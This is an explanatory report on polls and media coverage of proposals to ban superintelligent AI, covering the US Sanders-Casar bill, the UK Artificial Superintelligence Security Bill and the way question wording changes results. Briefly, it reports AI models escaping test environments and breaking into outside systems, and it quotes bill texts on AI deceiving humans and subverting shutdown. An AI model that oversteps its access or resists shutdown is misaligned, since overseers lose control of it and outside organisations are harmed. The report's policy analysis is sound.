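# Public and political attitudes toward banning superintelligent AI, and what media coverage does to them

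## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and how did the idea reach politics?

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether superintelligence can be built, and when. In *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, Nolan (2025) reported estimates as early as the late 2020s, as well as doubts that current technology can produce superintelligence at all. She named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies trying to build it.

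A ban on superintelligence would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI. In October 2025 the proposal was an open letter. By the end of September 2026, legislators had introduced bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament, and pollsters had asked the public about the idea in many ways. The letter, the bills and the poll questions do not all describe the same prohibition, or even the same technology.

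### Four demands

People who want to restrain AI development ask for at least four different things, and more than one of them is often called a "ban."

A permanent ban would forbid anyone from building superintelligence, with no condition under which it would be lifted. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to enact such a ban through their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

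A conditional ban would forbid the same thing until certain conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban that would last until there is public support and a scientific consensus on safety.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. It applies to the models companies plan to build next, whether or not superintelligence is near. In evidence to Parliament, the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) called for a pause on the most advanced systems.

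Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. Mondaq describes calls of this kind from industry, academia and policymakers in 2026.

A person can support one of these positions and reject the other. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be worth having once safety research catches up could favour a pause and reject a permanent ban. Someone who wants better medical software next year, but never wants superintelligence, could favour the ban and reject the pause. The organisers of the Statement were close to the second position. Hardin (2026) wrote in their press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that the signatories were not trying to slow AI development and wanted controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

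The strictness of a conditional ban depends on who decides whether the conditions are met, and the Statement does not specify who that would be or what threshold would apply. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Journalists were less careful with these terms, as when Transformer, a publication on AI policy, ran the headline *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, and Nolan's report used both "ban" and "moratorium".

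The American bill adds to the confusion because it contains two of the four demands. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. A voter who hears about "the Sanders AI ban" could be judging either part. Sanders argued that merely pacing development would not be enough. In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he said that near a cliff "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes."

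### From open letters to bills

The demand for a pause came before the demand for a ban. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. None of the leading laboratories announced such a pause.

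Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no measures to reduce the risk, which probably made it easier for the heads of companies to sign.

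FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. FLI's website now dates the press release 27 March 2026, but Nolan's report appeared on the day of the launch. The Statement is again one sentence long, but this one calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. FLI released a poll of American adults with the Statement.

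Nolan counted more than 1,000 signatories besides the best-known names. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did five Nobel laureates. The list also included people who seldom appear together, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the broadcaster Glenn Beck; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Transformer highlighted signatories from the religious right, particularly Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was among Trump's earliest supporters. Transformer disclosed that its publisher receives money from FLI.

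Three weeks before the Statement, on 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that addressed superintelligence but would not ban it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers to submit advanced systems to federal testing. According to Legisletter's summary, the testers would have to assess artificial superintelligence, which the Act defines partly by its ability to operate autonomously for long periods.

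In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models; Anthropic and Meta later reported that their own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests, as MeriTalk recounts in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Bills followed within weeks. Sanders and Casar announced theirs on 3 September 2026, citing these incidents, and introduced it on 23 September. Some outlets, including MeriTalk, reported the announcement as the introduction, so accounts from early September describe a summary, not the final text. The bill was still in committee in November, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. It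 is a private member's bill, meaning one brought by a member who is not a minister, and few of these become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the same day that the government would not support the bill.

### What counts as superintelligence

A criminal law, unlike an open letter, must define its central term clearly enough for a court to tell whether a particular system falls under it. The Statement's one sentence doesn't define superintelligence, but FLI defined it in the press release as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". To meet that definition, a system would have to beat the best specialist in most fields, not just the average person.

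The American sponsors described the systems they wanted to ban in three different ways. The one-page summary released with the announcement on 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that could easily be modified to do so. That day's press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more loosely described systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting a command to shut down. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, their release described an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

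The British bill uses a different definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*: a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, and its draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

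| Text | Ability compared with humans | Power over people or states | End of the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 (Hardin) | Outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | No test | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| US summary, 3 September 2026 (Sanders and Casar) | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Alternatively, can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | None |
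| US release, 23 September 2026 (Orlando Advocate) | Exceeds humans across most domains | Alternatively, can destroy or disempower humanity | None |
| UK bill, September 2026 (Pinsent Masons) | No test | Can defeat state authorities and so seriously damage national security | None |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" is significant because a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what researchers mean by AGI. The summary of 3 September would therefore have outlawed AGI under the name of superintelligence. Axios noted that OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The earlier wording could arguably have covered a product already on the market. The later wording is further from covering existing products.

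The bill would also ban some systems below that line. Casar pointed reporters to a further prohibition, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' release partly supports this objection, since it states as fact that AI models can evade restrictions to hack computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Both claims can be true, so the bill's practical reach depends at least as much on its list of precursors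 as on its definition of superintelligence.

The British definition depends on whether a system could overpower the state, rather than on how it compares with human minds. It would cover a narrow system that could paralyse the armed forces, but not one that solved every open problem in mathematics and had no means of resisting the police. This ties the prohibition to the harm its supporters fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system has that ability. ControlAI's draft therefore restricts earlier stages of development. It would treat activities designed to produce a material improvement in certain skills, such as breaking into computer networks without human direction, as helping to develop superintelligence. It would also make it an offence to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building better ones. As in the American bill, these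 restrictions on precursors are the ones closest to current practice.

Politicians use the word even more loosely in speech. Casar, in remarks transcribed by Grabien as *Dem Rep. Casar*, described superintelligence as AI that goes "beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off", which is closer to the definition in Sobel's bill than to the one in Casar's own. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that American government documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" sounded fake. Common Dreams, in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, concluded that Trump did not know the technical meaning. If his usage spreads, some Americans will think of chatbots when pollsters ask about superintelligence.

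### Reading the polls and the coverage

Most polls on a ban survey about a thousand to a few thousand people, and how the pollster finds them affects how reliable the result is. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, for instance from a list of postal addresses, so statisticians can calculate how far off the result is likely to be by chance. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster then weights their answers, counting some people more than others, until the sample resembles the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. Weighting can't correct for differences the pollster hasn't measured, such as an unusual interest in technology.

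Pollsters also choose which group to represent. A sample of all adults comes closest to public opinion as a whole. A sample of likely voters leaves out people who probably will not vote, so it is more useful to a candidate but represents the country less well. Results from the two groups are not directly comparable.

For a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

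where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With 1,007 respondents, the square root of 0.25/1,007 is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about ±3.1 percentage points. A pollster with a sample of exactly this size may nonetheless report ±4.2. The extra point comes from weighting: when a few people count for two or three others, their individual quirks move the total more, and the sample carries less information than its size suggests. Here the 1,007 respondents are worth about as much as 545 in a simple random sample.

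The margin of error is larger when comparing two polls. If two independent polls each have a margin of ±4.2 points, the margin on the difference between them is about ±5.9, so a four-point rise from one to the next could easily be chance. The formula assumes that respondents were drawn at random. Opt-in panels don't do this, so the margins their pollsters publish rest on the assumption that weighting has removed the bias. No margin of error covers the effect of question wording, which can be far larger than three or four points.

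Media research distinguishes three kinds of influence. Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people and politicians think about, as distinct from what they think of them. Framing is the effect of an issue's description on people's view of it. For example, Sanders's office described the incidents of 2026 as AI "escaping human control", while Mondaq traced Anthropic's cases to a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, which had left the models with internet access. Persuasion is a change of opinion caused by a message that gives people reasons or evidence, or that comes from someone they trust.

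## How many people say they support a ban?

Between about 20% and 70% of Americans, depending on the question, have told pollsters they want a ban on superintelligent AI or some kind of halt to AI development. Very few polls have asked only about a permanent legal ban on superintelligence. Others ask about a pause, one combines a pause with a ban, and some ask whether anyone should build it, without mentioning a law.

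### The first polls, in 2023

One of the earliest figures comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs to track what Americans think about AI systems that might have minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports that 62.9% supported a ban on "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 64.4% supported a ban on data centres large enough to train such a system. The researchers surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They recruited people through commercial survey panels, matched the sample to census figures, weighted the answers and excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

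The 63% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI may partly reflect a general unease about strange technology rather than concern about superintelligence in particular. It was the least popular of the five bans in the survey. More people wanted to ban sentient AI (69.5%), humans enhanced with AI (71.1%) and robot-human hybrids (72.3%).

The surrounding questions may also have pushed the figure up. In an earlier survey that spring, Anthis and colleagues asked about three of the same bans alongside different questions, and support was 4.5 to 8 points lower. They suggest that the gap could be due to the later survey's greater focus on risks, its timing, or chance. They asked about smarter-than-human AI only in the later survey, so the focus on risks could have raised that result by a few points too.

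It is also unclear what respondents thought they were banning, because the survey didn't define artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median respondent expected AGI within two years, but "human-level" AI and superintelligence within five. Researchers often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, so many respondents evidently had something else in mind. The words "smarter than humans" in the ban question should have reduced the confusion, but probably didn't eliminate it.

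Even with these reservations, support for bans was much higher than people who follow the field had expected. Before the first AIMS survey in 2021, the researchers asked forecasters to predict the results. The median forecaster thought 24.4% of Americans would support a ban on sentient AI, and 57.7% did.

The team also checked whether a one-sided question could produce this kind of result. They copied a YouGov question that gave the arguments for the six-month pause, and 69.1% of respondents supported the pause. When they rewrote the question to give the critics' view instead, 65.9% supported it. The three-point difference suggests that most respondents were not simply following whichever argument they had just read.

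A second poll from 2023 gave almost the same number. In September the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% wanted regulation that would actively prevent superintelligent AI. The two polls used different samples and wording, and only one was done for an advocacy group, so their agreement is modest evidence that the figure was not just a result of one poll's sample, wording or sponsor.

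### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

FLI later commissioned a poll that distinguished permanent from conditional opposition. Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. FLI published the results on 19 October, three days before it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. It said that, to its knowledge, this was the first large public survey of American attitudes to AGI and superintelligence, although the AIMS researchers had asked a smaller sample about both two years earlier.

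Bryson Gillette's full results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), give a margin of error of ±2.2 points. That is the margin for a simple random sample of 2,000 people, so the firm seems not to have adjusted it for weighting, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Bryson Gillette used the term "superhuman AI", which it described to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It gave examples, such as inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations, and named Meta and OpenAI as companies that intend to build such systems. It also told respondents that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

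When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% of adults said it never should be. About 34% wanted it developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the firm classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

The main figure in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is the 64% who chose either of the first two answers, while Transformer led with the 30%. Both figures are accurate, but they measure support for different demands. The 64% is a reasonable estimate of support for the Statement, which asks for a prohibition until scientists and the public are satisfied. Only the 30% clearly agree with the idea behind the Sanders-Casar bill, that superintelligence should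 stay off limits for good. Neither answer mentions a law, and someone can believe a technology should never exist without wanting Congress to make building it a crime.

In a separate survey question that is easy to confuse with this one, 64% also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The pause was one of a list of approaches, and respondents could support as many as they liked. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, the most popular approach was slow, heavily regulated development, but 52% supported unrestricted development. Both had majority support, so some people must have supported both, even though they contradict each other. High support on a list like this shows that people find an approach acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they prefer it to the others.

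Respondents also answered a question about expert-level AI, described as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across many tasks. This is close to what researchers call AGI. 17% said it should never exist, and 40% wanted a halt until developers could show that it was controllable and safe. Opposition to superhuman AI was higher, mostly because more people said it should never exist.

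Most of those who objected to superhuman AI also objected to expert-level AI. Only 18% of them, or about 12% of all adults, were more relaxed about expert-level AI. This suggests that few Americans draw the line exactly between expert-level and superhuman systems, although campaigners for a ban often say they want to stop superintelligence while keeping other AI. Americans may well draw it lower, between autonomous expert-level systems and the chatbots they already use, but the survey did not test that.

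Many of the objectors also saw reasons to develop superhuman AI. Among all respondents, 67% thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. Most respondents (67%) expected someone to develop it despite the objections, while 23% expected governments or technical obstacles to prevent it.

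#### Do people who know more about AI object more?

Bryson Gillette reported that people who knew more about what AI can already do were more wary of superhuman AI. The firm asked respondents when AI would be able to do various things, then sorted them into three groups by how many existing abilities they recognised. In the group that recognised the most, 72% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once it was safe, against 64% of the middle group and 49% of the group that recognised the fewest.

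This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that fear of AI comes from ignorance, because the test partly measures concern about AI as well as knowledge of it. Two of the abilities that earned respondents a point were deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to have heard of both.

Other measures in the same survey point the opposite way. People who objected to superhuman AI were more likely than average to say they had little or no knowledge of AI, and 27% of them had never used an AI tool. Among those happy for development to continue, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI daily. But people who like a technology tend to overrate their understanding of it, and heavy users may work for companies that profit from AI. The survey doesn't show whether learning more about AI makes people more or less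 likely to support a ban.

### The polls of autumn 2026

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. In results released on 9 September 2026, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Of the recent polls that mention banning superintelligence, this one had the highest support and came closest to being a poll on actual legislation.

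Respondents had to accept or reject the bill's pause and its permanent ban together. Someone who wanted only one of them might have accepted both or rejected both, so the 68% doesn't measure how many voters support the ban on its own. Including a temporary pause may also have made the package seem more moderate.

Days later, the London research firm Public First ran a poll for Politico that put the choice differently and found much less support for stopping. It surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% favoured a pause to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know.

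IRTAFAX (2026), a Ukrainian-language outlet, described the two options in more detail. Respondents could agree that AI was already advanced enough and that further progress called for a pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of the large benefits for humanity. Because each option included a reason, respondents who might have agreed to a pause if nobody had mentioned its downsides had to weigh it against the benefits they might lose.

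In Politico's poll, 16% of Trump's 2024 voters and 13% of Kamala Harris's were undecided, compared with 22% of the whole sample. People who voted for neither candidate, including those who did not vote at all, must therefore have been undecided much more often. Data for Progress interviewed only likely voters and found about 7% who neither supported nor opposed the bill. Leaving out people who pay little attention to politics could explain part of the gap between 48% and 68%. It can't explain most of it, because support even among Harris voters in Politico's poll was ten points below Data for Progress's overall figure.

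Support for a pause was also lower than belief in the danger. According to Common Dreams, 63% of Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Only 48% of the sample backed a pause, so at least some of the people who saw that risk did not. They may have thought that a pause would fail, that China would carry on regardless, or that a moderate risk was worth taking.

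At the end of September, Bryson Gillette ran another poll, this time of 1,000 registered US voters. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

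Opposing companies' plans to build superintelligence is close to supporting a ban, but not the same as supporting one. Some of the 58% might accept superintelligence if a government or an international laboratory built it. Others might disapprove of the companies' plans but also distrust Congress to write the law. The result also doesn't update the firm's 2025 survey, because that survey sampled all adults and asked how superhuman AI should be developed, with an option to wait for proof of safety.

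### Party, age and sex

A ban on superintelligence has support in both American parties, but the gap between them varies widely from poll to poll. It is smallest in the Data for Progress poll, where 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the bill. If the three groups were about equal in size, each would have a margin of error of nearly five points, and chance could produce a gap almost as large as the nine points between the parties.

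The Politico poll shows a wider gap. Blaze Media grouped respondents by their 2024 vote and found that 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. With perhaps 700 Trump voters in the sample, that four-point lead is too small to distinguish from a tie. IRTAFAX reports that almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Trump has made the same argument against slowing down.

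The gap was wider still when The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of AI development. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Republicans may be more willing to ban superintelligence than to slow down AI in general, which could explain the difference. Superintelligence sounds more alien, and a pause threatens products and jobs that exist now. But the polls also differ in who they sampled, how they sorted people into political groups and what alternatives they offered, and no poll here asked the same Republicans about both. FLI's survey suggests only that the minority in favour of pressing ahead leans to the right. Of that group, 47% were Republican, while those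 who objected to superhuman AI were politically close to the country as a whole.

In FLI's survey, men were much more willing than women to let development go on, making up 66% of those who supported continuing towards superhuman AI under current conditions. The pattern by age is less clear. Those who objected in that survey were somewhat older than average, but the Los Angeles Times reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll of October 2026. Older people may be more inclined to reject superintelligence outright, and younger people may worry more about how quickly AI is arriving, but that is a guess from two surveys with different questions.

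### Other countries

Public First asked Politico's question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France as well as the United States, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country and a stated margin of error of ±2.2 points. IRTAFAX reports that support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%. American support for a pause was 48%, in the middle of the range. In all six countries, more people wanted a pause than wanted development to continue, but no country had a clear majority for a pause.

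The results were similar even though the six countries have very different stakes in the industry. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, and none are in Spain. Fear of AI was also fairly uniform, with between 55% and 65% in each country seeing at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% thinking the risk was very low or nonexistent. Attitudes followed party lines less in Europe and Canada than in the United States.

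This means that at least 45% in Britain favoured a pause, a week after Sobel presented his bill. That figure does not show how many would support the bill, which is narrower than a general pause.

In Russia, the science magazine Naked Science and the polling firm Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026 whether people were right to fear losing control of AI. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called such fears definitely justified and 41% probably justified. Together that is 59%, which the newspaper rounded up to "more than 60%". Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated. Concern rose steadily with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. The question covered only fear, and the Politico results show that people who see a danger do not always want to stop the technology.

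### What the independent polls find

Advocacy groups or firms with political clients produced most of the polls that mention superintelligence. FLI and the AI Policy Institute both campaign for restrictions on AI. Data for Progress works for progressive causes, and published its results within a week of two progressive politicians announcing their bill. Bryson Gillette is a communications firm that had already worked for FLI. The AIMS survey is harder to classify. The Sentience Institute, which runs it, has a research interest in the moral treatment of AI, but its researchers registered their plans in advance and published their data, which makes selective reporting much more difficult.

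Most polls by news organisations and universities have not asked about a ban. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, collects dozens of polls and claims in its opening lines that voters support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". The independent polls on its list support the claim about aggressive regulation. Gallup asked about safety rules, Fox News about a careful approach, Ipsos about slowing down and Pew about whether regulation would go far enough. FLI's survey is the only one on the list that asked whether advanced AI should be built at all.

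Two independent polls from September 2026 found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults four options for what AI companies should do. 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The same share in FLI's survey said that superhuman AI should never exist, but Quinnipiac's option is a temporary halt and applies to all powerful AI. According to its headline, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

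The table lists the polls that offered respondents a ban, a halt or an outright objection to superintelligence.

| Poll and date | Sample | Proposal | Result | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, May–July 2023 (Anthis and colleagues) | 1,099 US adults | Ban on AGI smarter than humans | 63% for | Research institute |
| YouGov, September 2023 (PC Gamer) | 1,118 US voters | Regulation to prevent superintelligent AI | 63% for | AI Policy Institute, an advocate |
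| FLI survey, September–October 2025 (Bryson Gillette) | 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 30% never; about 34% only once safe; 16% under current conditions | FLI, an advocate |
| Data for Progress, published 9 September 2026 (Common Dreams) | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against | Progressive pollster |
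| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 (Blaze Media) | 2,064 US adults | Pause, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue | News organisation |
| The same poll in six countries (IRTAFAX) | Over 2,000 adults in each | Pause, or continue | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue | News organisation |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | US adults | Four options on the pace of AI | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | University |
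| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 US registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed | Communications firm |

The independent polls suggest that most Americans think AI is moving too fast and that between 30% and 48% would pause its development. They don't show how many would ban superintelligence, because none of the polls by news organisations or universities in the table included that question. The AIMS survey did, but in 2023, before any legislator had proposed such a ban.

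The two kinds of poll asked about different technologies, so the gap between them isn't a measure of bias. People may well be readier to give up superintelligence than the next version of a product they use. FLI's survey gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it asked the same people about two levels of AI. It found that 57% wanted expert-level AI never to be developed, or only once it was safe, and 64% wanted the same for superhuman AI. That is a difference of seven points, while Politico's 48% is 16 points below the 64%. If the comparison is fair, the technology explains less than half of the gap, and the rest comes from the sample, the wording or the choice of answers.

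Sponsored polls do not always find high support for a ban, either. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between safety standards and an outright ban. Only 21% chose the ban, according to the institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority*.

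## Why do polls on the same idea give such different answers?

The answers differ mainly because the questions offer different alternatives. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey of likely voters, 21% chose a ban over mandatory safety standards, but 63% chose the same ban when the alternative was no regulation. The sample, date and sponsor were the same for both questions, so they can't explain the 42-point gap.

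### Standards, a ban or nothing

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, recruiting them from opt-in panels. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full question wording. Voters compared three approaches, two at a time. With no regulation, developers would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal acts. With "regulatory guardrails", developers would have to guard against extreme risks from their most advanced models, such as a model helping someone make bioweapons or evading human control. With a ban, building systems more powerful than today's would be "illegal for the time being", until research proved they would be safe.

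| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Standards or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |

These answers are consistent. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose standards over a ban, and a ban over no regulation. If everyone answered both questions about the ban, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards.

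The 21% are the people who would rather have a ban than standards. The 63% also include people who would accept a ban if they couldn't have standards, so neither figure alone measures "support for a ban".

Voters read almost exactly the same description of a temporary ban in both questions, but the AI Policy Institute's online summary labels the ban differently each time. It says that voters preferred standards to "an outright ban", but that "a temporary ban" beat no rules at all. The 42-point gap therefore doesn't show whether people prefer temporary bans to permanent ones.

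The institute asked about banning any model even slightly more powerful than current ones, rather than about banning superintelligence. A voter who objected only to superintelligence therefore had good reason to reject the ban, and the 21% figure may understate how many people would choose a ban on superintelligence over standards. It may also overstate how many would choose a permanent ban, since the ban in the survey would end once research showed that more powerful systems were safe.

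The institute reads the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. This is plausible, because most of the ban's support disappeared once voters could choose standards instead. But the descriptions of the options also favoured standards. Voters read that guardrails would address bioweapons and loss of control, but they read of no danger that a ban would avert. Voters who believed the descriptions were therefore comparing a ban with guardrails that work. Many people who want a ban doubt that anyone knows how to build such guardrails, and the institute's own report lists the control of advanced AI as an unsolved problem among the arguments for regulation.

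The alternative a poll offers also affects how partisan a ban looks. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban over no regulation, but only eight points more likely to choose it over standards. With about 350 people in each group, chance alone could produce the eight-point gap.

The institute found the same pattern when it asked about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred no new data centres in their community. That share fell to 38% when the data centre came with AI guardrails. This 19-point drop is less than half the drop for the ban on more powerful AI, perhaps because AI rules don't address a data centre's noise or electricity use.

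### Approval, forced choice and the option to slow down

Data for Progress got its 68% by asking voters to support or oppose a single proposal. People answering such a question compare the proposal with whatever they think would happen otherwise, and the pollster can't tell what that is. Someone who expects Congress to do nothing about AI may support a ban that they would reject if they thought safety standards were likely.

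Polls on data centres give a rough idea of the difference. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. Those shares are well above both of the AI Policy Institute's figures for a local ban. The comparison is loose because opposing a building is not quite the same as wanting to ban it, and the two polls sampled different populations.

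Asking people to choose between two approaches does not always lower support, though. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Three of the questions were about much the same policy, a review of advanced models before their release, and support hardly varied. When asked about a formal review alone, 65% supported it. The same share chose a required review over a voluntary one, and 68% chose a review like the one for new drugs over light-touch oversight. The lowest and highest figures were for different proposals, with 59% supporting government testing for national security risks and 78% choosing guardrails over no regulation.

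Answers depend more on how extreme the alternative is. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 8% of voters chose no regulation over standards. Minimal regulation is easier to defend than none, and the Rutgers question gave people a reason to choose it, which was to promote innovation. The word "strict" may also have put some people off.

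Offering a moderate option, such as slowing down, can reduce support for stopping AI development even when nobody's view of the danger has changed. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most wanted AI development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop completely. Competition with China and hopes for medicine were among the reasons for not stopping. Yet most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

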